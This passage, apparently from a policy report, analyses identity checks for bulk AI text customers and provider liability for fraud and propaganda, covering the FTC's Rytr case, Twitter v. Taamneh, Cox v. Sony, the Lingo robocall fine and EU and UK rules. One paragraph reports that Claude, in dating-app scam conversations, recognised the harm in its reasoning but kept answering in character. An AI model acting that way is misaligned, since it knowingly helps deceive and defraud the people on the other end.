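Anthropic accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries. It rejects photocopies, expired documents, student cards, temporary paper IDs and digital IDs, including mobile driving licences. These exclusions make forgery harder, but they also shut out refugees who have only a temporary permit and people with an expired passport and no other accepted document. In 2022, the World Bank estimated that about 850 million people had no official identity document.

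Few of those people would order content in bulk, but small firms can have similar trouble. A translator working alone may not have the registration number that Anthropic requires of organisations. She would then have to verify as an individual, and her personal documents would become part of a business record.

Strict checks at banks can leave people without access to financial services. Judge and Kashyap describe a three-way conflict between effective enforcement, civil liberties and financial inclusion. They think the American system is so inefficient that it could improve on some of these without sacrificing the others, for instance by dropping reports that nobody reads. AI providers could probably make similar improvements, such as accepting more kinds of document from customers who order product descriptions while requiring a passport from those who order election material.

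### The advantage of being large

Compliance costs burden small companies most. Suppose a provider must spend $300,000 a year on staff, software and audits before it checks a single customer. That comes to $30 per customer for a provider with 10,000 customers, but $1,000 per customer for a new provider with 300.

The 19 institutions in the Bank Policy Institute's study each had at least about $50 billion in assets, and they employed an average of more than 700 people each on anti-money-laundering compliance. Few AI start-ups could hire that many. If a law required bank-style checks from every provider, customers might be left with three or four large providers, and a mistaken ban by one would then do more damage.

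A company can also sell verification. Meta charges businesses up to $349.99 a month for a badge, extra support and protection from impersonation, and its managers feared that verifying everyone for free would reduce that income. AI providers could likewise be tempted to sell a trusted status that honest customers need to do their work.

Exempting small providers would help them compete, but abusers would know which providers to use. A shared checking service might be better. It would vet each customer once and confirm the result to any provider, and providers would pay per check instead of building their own vetting departments. But the service would be a very attractive target for hackers.

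### Checking only businesses

One way to protect private individuals is to check only companies. Much of what a provider would ask a company is already public, and a company has a weaker claim to anonymity than a person. Individuals could keep using models without showing an identity document, but with a low limit on how much they generate.

This would have covered LKM and BBS, but a provider would struggle to find out who owned such a company, at least in the United States. GAO reported in 2026 that the Treasury's March 2025 exemption released about 99 percent of the entities that previously had to report their owners. Searches of the ownership register by the six federal agencies with access had already fallen sharply before the exemption, and they mostly stayed low afterward.

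The cap for individuals is the bigger weakness. The operator in Bangladesh had already spread the work over 29 accounts, so the provider would need a way to apply the cap to the person instead of the account.

### Proving one thing without a name

Privacy-preserving credentials could do that without giving the provider anyone's passport. An issuer, such as a government office or a bank, would check the document once and put a digital credential on the customer's phone. When the customer signed up with a provider, the phone would prove that a real person held the credential and send a code. That person's code would always be the same at that provider but different at every other, so companies could not combine their records.

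The Bangladeshi operator could then have opened one account with Anthropic under his or her credential, and a ban would have applied to any later attempt to open another. Anthropic would not have learned the operator's name, and neither would a government that demanded Anthropic's records. If the system kept a sealed link between names and credentials, a court could still order the issuer to reveal a name, though many dissidents would reasonably distrust such a link.

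Credentials would not stop people from renting out their identities, perhaps for the $30 each suggested earlier. They also would not show who owns a company or what its clients want. Anthropic could not use them under its present rules, since it does not accept digital IDs.

Business checks and credentials work well together because each covers cases the other misses. A company would give its name and purpose, while an individual would only have to prove that they weren't already using another account. LKM would still get through if it gave plausible answers.

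### An illustrative break-even

The following calculation uses invented numbers to show what identity checks would have to achieve to be worth their cost. The provider discussed earlier has 10,000 bulk customers, of whom 20 are abusive. Suppose that checking a customer costs $50, more than Meta's $20 quote because business checks take longer, and that the checks stop six of the abusers. That share is close to the 29 percent fall in scam advertisements that was the largest Meta measured.

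- Cost of checks: 10,000 × $50 = $500,000.
- Cost per abuser stopped: $500,000 ÷ 6 ≈ $83,333.

The checks pay for themselves only if each of the six would otherwise have caused over $83,000 of harm. Changing one assumption at a time moves the answer a long way:

| Assumption | Total cost | Abusers stopped | Break-even harm per abuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $500,000 | 6 | $83,333 |
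| A check costs $20 | $200,000 | 6 | $33,333 |
| Three of the six carry on with another model | $500,000 | 3 | $166,667 |
| 100 honest customers leave, each worth $1,000 | $600,000 | 6 | $100,000 |
| The provider checks only the 118 customers its software flags, and reviews each by hand | $157,500 | 5 | $31,500 |

The last row assumes that a reviewer spends 21.41 hours on each flagged customer, as banks do on a suspicious activity report, at $60 an hour. The documents would cost $5,900 and the reviewers about $151,600. The row also assumes that the checks and the review together stop only five of the 18 abusers the software flagged. Careful reviewers should catch more, and if they stopped 16, the break-even harm would fall to about $9,800. The row leaves out the cost of the monitoring software, the cost of reading customers' text, and the resulting loss of privacy.

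Vetting for fraud could pass this test. OpenAI's evidence suggests that the "Date Bait" gang was making thousands of dollars a day. At $3,000 a day, its victims would lose $83,333 in about 28 days, so stopping one such gang a month earlier would justify its share of the cost of the checks.

The harm from propaganda is much harder to put a dollar value on, particularly when hardly anyone reads it. If LKM's articles had misled 1,000 people, the harm to each would have to be worth about $83 for the original example to break even, or almost $1,700 if they had misled only 50.

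## Liability when bulk output is used for fraud or manipulation

The break-even calculation treats victims' losses as a cost to the provider, but the men whom "Date Bait" defrauded bear those losses themselves unless a court or regulator makes someone else pay. If providers had to compensate victims, they would have a financial reason to work out which checks were worthwhile.

### Four legal routes to a provider

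Victims and regulators have four main ways to pursue a provider over what a customer did. Some involve secondary liability, which is legal responsibility for helping or enabling someone else's wrongdoing. Others treat the provider's own conduct as illegal.

| Route | What the provider must have known | What it must have done |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Nothing specific, if a careful company would have foreseen the harm | Failed to take reasonable care and so caused a loss |
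| Aiding and abetting | That the customer was committing a wrong | Given substantial help |
| Supplying the means of deception | That the customer would deceive people, or facts that gave it reason to know | Supplied the product or service |
| Breach of a statutory duty | Usually nothing | Failed to do what the statute requires |

In a negligence case, a victim would not have to prove that the provider knew about the scam. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test of reasonable care in a 1947 case. Under this test, a company should take a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

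Suppose 15 percent of the accounts that a provider's software flags are abusive, as in the earlier example. A 21.41-hour review at $60 an hour costs about $1,285. If the review would reliably expose an abuser, it is worth doing whenever the loss it would prevent exceeds $1,285 ÷ 0.15, or about $8,570. A scam that makes $3,000 a day passes that figure in three days, so a provider that skipped the review would look careless.

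The victim would still struggle to win a case against the provider. American courts rarely require a company to protect strangers from its customers, and they are even more reluctant when the only loss is money. The victim must also prove that the provider's carelessness caused the loss, and the provider could argue that the gang would have used another model. British Columbia's suit against OpenAI tests a similar duty, but it concerns deaths rather than financial losses.

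Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrong, and prosecutors in a federal criminal case must also prove that the helper intended the crime to succeed. Liability for supplying the means of deception comes from the federal ban on deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces and victims cannot sue under. It could apply to fake reviews and dating scams, but probably not to LKM's political articles. A statutory duty is the simplest to enforce, but no US federal law yet requires AI providers to vet bulk customers.

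### Rytr and the 39,200 handbag reviews

In 2024, the FTC tried to punish Rytr, which sold a writing tool, for supplying the means of deception. The tool had 43 settings for text such as e-mails, product descriptions and story plots. One setting, available from April 2021, was "Testimonial & Review". A subscriber chose a language and a tone, typed a few keywords and received up to three reviews. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, subscribers could generate unlimited text for $29 a month, and Rytr earned $3.8 million between June 2022 and May 2023.

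One user typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo". The tool wrote a review in the voice of a delighted owner whose dog was shedding less and had a shinier coat. The FTC argued that because the user had supplied none of these details, anyone who posted such a review would almost certainly be deceiving readers.

Rytr's records also showed that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, at least 240,000 in total. Another 114 had each generated over 1,000, and 630 had each generated over 100, though the FTC did not say whether the larger groups include the smaller ones. One subscriber produced more than 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services. In December 2022, another produced over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches, nearly one a minute around the clock. At $29 a month, each of those reviews cost less than a tenth of a cent.

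The FTC charged Rytr with giving subscribers the means to deceive and with an unfair practice likely to fill the market with fake reviews. It also alleged that the tool had little or no legitimate use. Rytr settled. The FTC published the complaint and proposed order on September 25, 2024, after a three-to-two vote, and approved the final order on December 16. The order banned Rytr from selling any service dedicated to or promoted for generating reviews, and required twenty years of compliance reports, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Using AI for Product Reviews and Testimonials*.

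*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) traced the FTC's theory to a 1922 case about a clothing company that falsely labelled its goods as wool. The shops knew the labels were false, but their customers did not, and the Supreme Court held the company responsible. Ferguson argued that Rytr was different because it had made no false statement to anyone and its tool could help an honest customer write an honest review. He wrote that, by the FTC's reasoning, makers of pencils and word processors would be breaking the law too.

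Ferguson accepted that a company can be liable for selling a product with honest uses if it knows, or has reason to know, that a particular buyer will use the product to deceive. His example was Waltham Watch, which a court held liable after it licensed its trademark to a clock seller, learned that the seller was misleading people and did nothing.

In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), Holyoak objected that the FTC had not shown that anyone had posted a review generated with Rytr. She thought the drafts could be useful even when wrong, since a sentence about shedding might remind a dog owner to mention it. She also noted that the high review totals might have built up over months or years.

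Members of the public disagreed as well. Consumer Reports (2024) told the FTC that fake reviews persist partly because platforms that tolerate or facilitate them face no consequences. SIIA, a software industry association, replied in its *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024) that this kind of liability requires active participation and knowledge.

Ferguson later became the FTC's chairman, and in December 2025 he and the only other commissioner, Mark Meador, voted to cancel the order. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order Pursuant to White House AI Action* describes this as the agency's first step under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which called for a review of FTC orders that burden AI innovation. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely repeats the dissents. It states that Rytr had not written deceptive marketing itself, that its tool was not inherently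 deceptive, and that the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew or should have known that subscribers were deceiving people.

The dissenters were right that the FTC had condemned the whole tool on thin evidence. But one subscriber generated 39,200 reviews of counterfeit handbags in a month, which is more than anyone needs from a drafting aid, even if each request produced three versions and there were only about 13,000 requests. The FTC could have argued that Rytr had reason to know about that subscriber, which is the test Ferguson himself accepted. It could also have asked for a milder remedy, such as a limit of 100 reviews per subscriber. That would have affected at most 768 people and left the feature available to everyone else, although Rytr had already withdrawn it by then.

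Because Rytr settled, no court decided who was right. A future commission could try the theory again, and would have a stronger case if it could match a customer's published reviews to the provider's records.

### Serving a customer under suspicion

Two Supreme Court decisions suggest how much help a company can give a wrongdoer before it becomes liable. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. A federal statute allows such claims against anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an act of terrorism. The relatives argued that the companies had known for years that the group used their services to recruit and raise money.

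The Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that the companies could be liable only if they had consciously and culpably taken part in the attack, and that knowing in general that terrorists used their services was not enough. The companies had treated the group's supporters like any other users, including when their software recommended content, and failing to remove them did not amount to helping with the attack.

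The Court said a company might still be liable if it supplies something dangerous or serves a customer in an unusual way. It cited a 1943 decision about Direct Sales, a drug company that mailed morphine to a country doctor. The doctor eventually ordered hundreds of times what an ordinary doctor needed, so the company must have known that he was not treating patients with it.

*Direct Sales* is the best precedent for treating a large order as evidence of guilt, but the Court explained that this inference is much weaker for ordinary goods than for restricted ones such as morphine. It had earlier cleared suppliers who sold sugar to bootleggers. Text is much more like sugar, because a shop with forty thousand products can honestly use a very large amount of it. The handbag reviews are closer to morphine, since no honest buyer would need so many.

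*Cox v. Sony* made it even harder to hold a supplier liable, at least in copyright. Sony and other music companies sued Cox, an internet provider, over customers who shared pirated songs. Cox had received more than 160,000 notices about these customers. Nova Southeastern University's *Supreme Court Sends DMCA Safe Harbor to the Dustbin* reports that Cox terminated 32 customers for repeat infringement. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

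On March 25, 2026, the Court ruled unanimously for Cox. Mann explains in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider* that a company is now liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. The copyright owner must prove that the company encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. Knowing that a customer will infringe is not enough. Ochoa (2026) writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the ruling seemingly ended a standard that appeals courts had used for over fifty years, under which a company was liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it.

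Suppose a researcher sends Anthropic convincing evidence that a customer is writing fake testimonials, and Anthropic keeps serving the customer for three months. Under copyright law's test, Anthropic would probably win, because it neither encouraged the deception nor built Claude for it. Under the rule from the Waltham Watch case, it could easily lose, because it kept serving a customer it knew was deceiving people. *Cox* does not overrule Waltham Watch, which concerned a different statute, but providers will surely cite *Cox*, and Mann expects lawyers to use it in disputes about AI systems that stray from what their designers intended.

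Providers are also more involved than Cox was, because their models write each testimonial to order, whereas Cox carried songs that other people had recorded. A court might see that as a tailored service, or it might decide that only the design of the whole model matters. A provider that raised a suspected customer's limits or assigned it an account manager would be in a worse position than one that left an automated account running.

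Courts may also have to decide whether a model's observations count as its provider's knowledge. In a few of the dating-app conversations, Claude recognised the harm while reasoning but still answered in character. Courts normally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn at work, but Claude is not an employee, and probably nobody at Anthropic had read those conversations at the time. A victim's lawyer would certainly ask for those conversations. If courts counted such reasoning as knowledge, providers would have a strong reason to make their models act on it or to stop storing it.

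### Section 230 and generated text

A provider might also try to block a claim with Section 230, a 1996 law that stops American courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. This is why people generally cannot sue Facebook over a stranger's post. The law does not protect a service that is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information.

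Those who think Section 230 covers AI output argue that the customer supplies the prompt and decides what to publish, while the model is a neutral tool that rearranges existing material. They note that search engines summarise other people's pages without losing protection. Opponents reply that a model composes sentences nobody gave it. At oral argument in a related case in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written poetry and polemics go beyond selecting content and may not be protected. The law's two original sponsors have said they did not mean it to cover generative AI.

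Liability may depend on who supplied the harmful part. In 2008, a federal appeals court held that a flat-sharing website lost its protection for compulsory questions that led users to state discriminatory preferences, but kept it for comments that users wrote freely. By that reasoning, Rytr would have a weak defence for the dog shampoo review, because its tool invented the details that would have misled readers. A provider would have a better defence if a scammer wrote the lie and asked a model only to translate it. The case of the Kenyan marketer, who supplied topics and draft tweets, falls in between.

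Section 230 does not block federal criminal charges. A provider that relied on it would also have trouble claiming the same text as its own constitutionally protected speech, since it would have told the court that the words were someone else's.

### The phone company that relied on a form

The Lingo case shows that a company with a duty to know its customers can be penalized without proof that it knew of any wrongdoing. On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary, 9,581 phone calls played an imitation of President Biden's voice telling people not to vote. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, hired Voice Broadcasting, which used the equipment of a related company, Life Corporation. Life passed 3,978 of the calls to the phone company Lingo Telecom.

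Lingo signed all of these calls with the highest level of caller verification, vouching for the customer's link to the number shown. That number belonged to a local political operative's household. In its *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found that Lingo had relied on a one-page form from July 2021, on which Life had ticked a box promising to identify its own customers and check their numbers. The FCC held that Lingo could not hand its whole duty to a customer, and proposed a fine of $1,000 for each of the 2,000 calls Lingo had verified.

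Lingo settled for $1 million in August 2024, or about $251 per call it carried. The FCC's *Order* (2024) records that Lingo had also relied on earlier research into Life and on 16 years of its calling patterns. The law firm Perkins Coie noted that nothing in the settlement indicated that Lingo knew what the calls were about.

Lingo paid specifically for vouching wrongly. It would probably have avoided this charge if it had used a lower level of verification, which means that the company knows the customer but has not confirmed the number. An AI provider that gave customers a "verified" badge would run a similar risk.

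Lingo also had to tighten its checks. It must now obtain a corporate customer's registration, tax number and address, evidence of what the business does, and confirmation that no court or agency has ruled against it over robocalls. It may not accept cryptocurrency, gift cards or cash. An established company like Life could probably pass most of these checks, much as LKM could pass a provider's. Lingo may also give its highest verification only to numbers that Lingo itself assigned, a condition that would have been more useful in January 2024 than the customer checks.

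Simington (2024) voted for the proposed fine but called it "back-door rulemaking through enforcement" in *Statement of Commissioner Nathan Simington*. The FCC had never told phone companies that such a form was inadequate, and he thought Lingo had probably followed industry standards. His criticism would apply more strongly to AI providers, which have no agreed standard for vetting.

The company whose software cloned the voice faced no equivalent penalty. A magician Kramer had paid told NBC News that he made the recording with ElevenLabs' software for $1. The FCC's caller verification rules apply to phone companies, so they did not cover ElevenLabs.

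### Duties in Europe and Britain

European and British law puts most duties to prevent fraud and manipulation on platforms and banks, but the EU's AI Act also regulates model providers directly. They must document their general-purpose models and mark synthetic output so that software can detect it. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which a voluntary code of practice takes to include harmful manipulation. The Act does not require providers to identify their customers.

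Publishers have to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. LKM could have claimed that exemption, and readers would have struggled to disprove the claim because the reporters named on every page were invented.

The EU's Digital Services Act protects a company that hosts users' content from liability unless the company learns of illegal content and fails to act quickly. The Act forbids governments to impose general monitoring, but a host does not lose protection merely because it searches for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce risks to elections. These duties apply to companies that store or spread users' content or run a search engine, so most of them probably would not apply to an API that returns an article to one customer.

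A new EU directive on defective products covers software sold after December 9, 2026. It provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses, such as savings sent to a scammer. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove causation.

Banks in the euro area must now check whether a payee's name matches the account before a customer sends a transfer. Under a November 2025 agreement between EU negotiators, banks would also have to refund customers deceived by someone posing as the bank. The banks could then recover the money from a platform that knew about the fraudulent content and left it up.

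Since October 2024, Britain has gone further by requiring banks to reimburse most consumers whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. Grossly negligent customers may get nothing, and the scheme excludes cryptocurrency.

Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud, in force since September 2025, applies to large organisations whose staff, agents or other associates commit fraud to benefit the organisation or its clients. Buying a service does not make a customer an associate, so an AI provider would not be guilty simply because a scam gang opened an account. A large provider might be guilty if one of its salespeople knowingly helped the gang in order to win its business. An organisation can defend itself by proving that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

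| Law | Model provider | Platform | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documentation, marking and, for the most capable models, risk reduction | No separate duty to vet users | No separate duty to vet payments |
| EU Digital Services Act | Mainly where it hosts shared content or offers search | Act on known illegal content; the largest assess election risks | None for payments |
| EU payment rules | None | Repay banks after ignoring known fraud, under the 2025 agreement | Check payees' names; refund some victims, under the agreement |
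| UK refund scheme | None | None | Share the cost of refunds |
| UK failure to prevent fraud | If large, answer for staff and associates | The same | The same |
| UK Online Safety Act | Mainly where users share content or search | Reduce the risk of fraud and foreign interference | None for payments |

### What each standard rewards

A rule that imposes liability only for actual knowledge can reward a provider for not checking its customers. Suppose each of the 20 abusers in the earlier example causes $50,000 of harm. A provider that never checks owes nothing because it doesn't know about any of them. A competitor that reviews flagged accounts might identify 16 abusers, ban 14 immediately and delay a decision on the other two. It could prevent $700,000 of harm and still owe $100,000 for the two accounts it left active.

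Wilful blindness gives courts a partial answer. According to Ochoa, the Supreme Court's test in patent cases requires that the defendant believe there is a high probability of wrongdoing and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who tells staff not to open a damning report would meet that test. A provider that never built any monitoring might not, because it has formed no belief about any particular customer. Offering zero data retention would not usually meet the test either, since hospitals and law firms have good reasons to ask for it.

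A "reason to know" standard closes more of the gap. The FTC used it in 2024 when it proposed to punish companies that supply tools for impersonating businesses or government agencies. According to Ferguson, an earlier draft had no knowledge requirement, and many people objected that it would make unwitting suppliers strictly liable. Under "reason to know", billing records and tips that a provider ignored could count against it. But a flag alone is weak evidence, as the calculations on false alarms showed, so a court should ask what a reasonable reviewer would have concluded, not just whether software raised an alert.

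Strict liability would make a provider pay compensation regardless of what it knew. Nobody would have to define adequate vetting, because each provider would spend money on checks only as long as they saved it more in compensation than they cost. The 20 abusers would cost the provider $1 million, or $100 for each of its 10,000 bulk customers. That would add about 50% to a $201 order like LKM's.

Providers would spread the cost unevenly, though. Suppose 300 of those customers are small political marketing agencies and six of them are abusive. The 300 agencies would cost the provider an average of $1,000 each. If a typical agency brought in $400 of profit, the provider would do best to refuse all 300, including the 294 honest ones. Banks sometimes drop whole groups of customers for the same reason.

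Strict liability also depends on tracing a text to its source. A provider that kept good records would help victims prove their cases, while one that deleted everything might never be identified. For propaganda, a court would also have to set a monetary value on the harm of misleading a reader, and a government could exploit that power to make providers stop serving its critics.

### Designing a safe harbour

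A safe harbour would give honest providers some certainty about what they must do to avoid liability. American copyright law has had one for internet companies since 1998. Ochoa explains that, to qualify, companies must have a reasonable policy of cutting off repeat infringers, and hosts must also remove infringing material after receiving notice. Companies do not have to monitor their users.

After *Cox*, that bargain offers little to companies that only provide internet access. According to the National Law Review, Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that they no longer have a reason to adopt such policies, because they face no realistic liability without them. Cox's side conceded in court that the safe harbour would not "do anything at all" under the majority's rule, the Mass Law Blog reports. *Getting Online Copyright Right* defends the decision, arguing that lower courts had confused the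 conditions of the safe harbour with ordinary liability law. Even if that is correct, a safe harbour for AI providers would achieve little unless Congress or the states also created a liability for it to limit.

Vetting could also become a formality if the law protected any provider that collected a passport and a registration number. Lingo had a signed form on file, and it did not stop any of the calls. Under such a law, LKM's provider would have had complete paperwork and full immunity. The FCC avoided this by stating in Lingo's settlement that following the new procedures is no defence to future violations, but a company then has less to gain from doing more than the minimum.

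A better design would test whether the checks work:

- The provider would be protected over customers about whom it had no specific warning, provided that it verified bulk customers and reviewed suspicious patterns.
- After a credible tip with evidence, it would have a short deadline to investigate, perhaps five working days, or one if victims were already paying. Missing the deadline would end its protection for that customer.
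- Auditors would place test orders modelled on known cases, without warning, and publish how many the provider caught.
- The provider would still pay a small fixed share of proven fraud losses, so that it never became indifferent to them.

The deadline for responding to a tip matters most, because it concerns one customer and leaves a dated record. But malicious people could abuse it, such as a competitor who sends false tips about an honest agency. A tip should therefore require the provider to investigate the customer, but not to ban it. Audits would work less well over time if providers learned to recognise the test orders. Regulators would also need to publish the standard before enforcing it, as Simington wanted for phone companies.

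### Who can prevent the harm more cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. When bulk output is used for fraud or manipulation, providers and platforms can each reasonably argue that the other could have prevented the harm more cheaply.

LKM's operation is a reason to hold providers responsible. Anthropic could stop the writing by closing one account, while X would have had to find and remove at least 320. Anthropic also had all the articles in one place, along with instructions showing that one customer was writing for about 70 newsrooms. By the earlier estimate, a cheap model could have read everything for about $4. X saw only the links and the accounts that posted them, and a reader of one of the websites saw even less.

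Platforms can concentrate on the few posts that spread. Most of the propaganda in the providers' reports had almost no audience, so a provider that investigates all of it spends most of its effort on articles with few readers. A platform can wait until a network starts to attract attention, and it can also act on posts from open-weight models. Waiting is risky close to an election, when a false story may do its damage within a day.

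Platforms also have a poor record when prevention costs them money. Meta estimated that verifying advertisers would cost far more than it wanted to spend, and it sold advertising to customers it suspected of fraud. A provider has less temptation to keep a suspect customer in a case like LKM's, where a ban would cost it a couple of hundred dollars in revenue. The temptation is greater with large resellers and businesses like the dating-app studio, which may buy far more.

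The bank often has the best chance to prevent losses from a scam, because it can delay a payment after every earlier check has failed. It also knows exactly how much the victim lost. But it may see only an ordinary transfer to a new payee, and it cannot help someone who pays in cryptocurrency. In "Date Bait", both the platform that sold the advertisements and OpenAI, whose model helped write the messages, had evidence that a bank would have lacked.

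Which company can prevent harm at the lowest cost therefore depends on the type of harm. Platforms are usually better placed to limit propaganda, since they can see whether it is spreading. Providers are better placed to stop a fraudulent chatbot while it is talking to people, or to refuse to build software like BBS's dashboards, which a platform may never see. Making victims work out which company that was in each case would be unfair to them and expensive for the courts.

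The European agreement on payments suggests a solution to this. The bank refunds the victim first and then recovers the money from a platform that ignored a warning. Lawmakers could let the bank or platform make the same claim against a model provider that had received specific evidence about a scammer and missed its deadline to investigate. A victim who lost €10,000 after such a warning would get the money back before the companies settled which of them should have acted.
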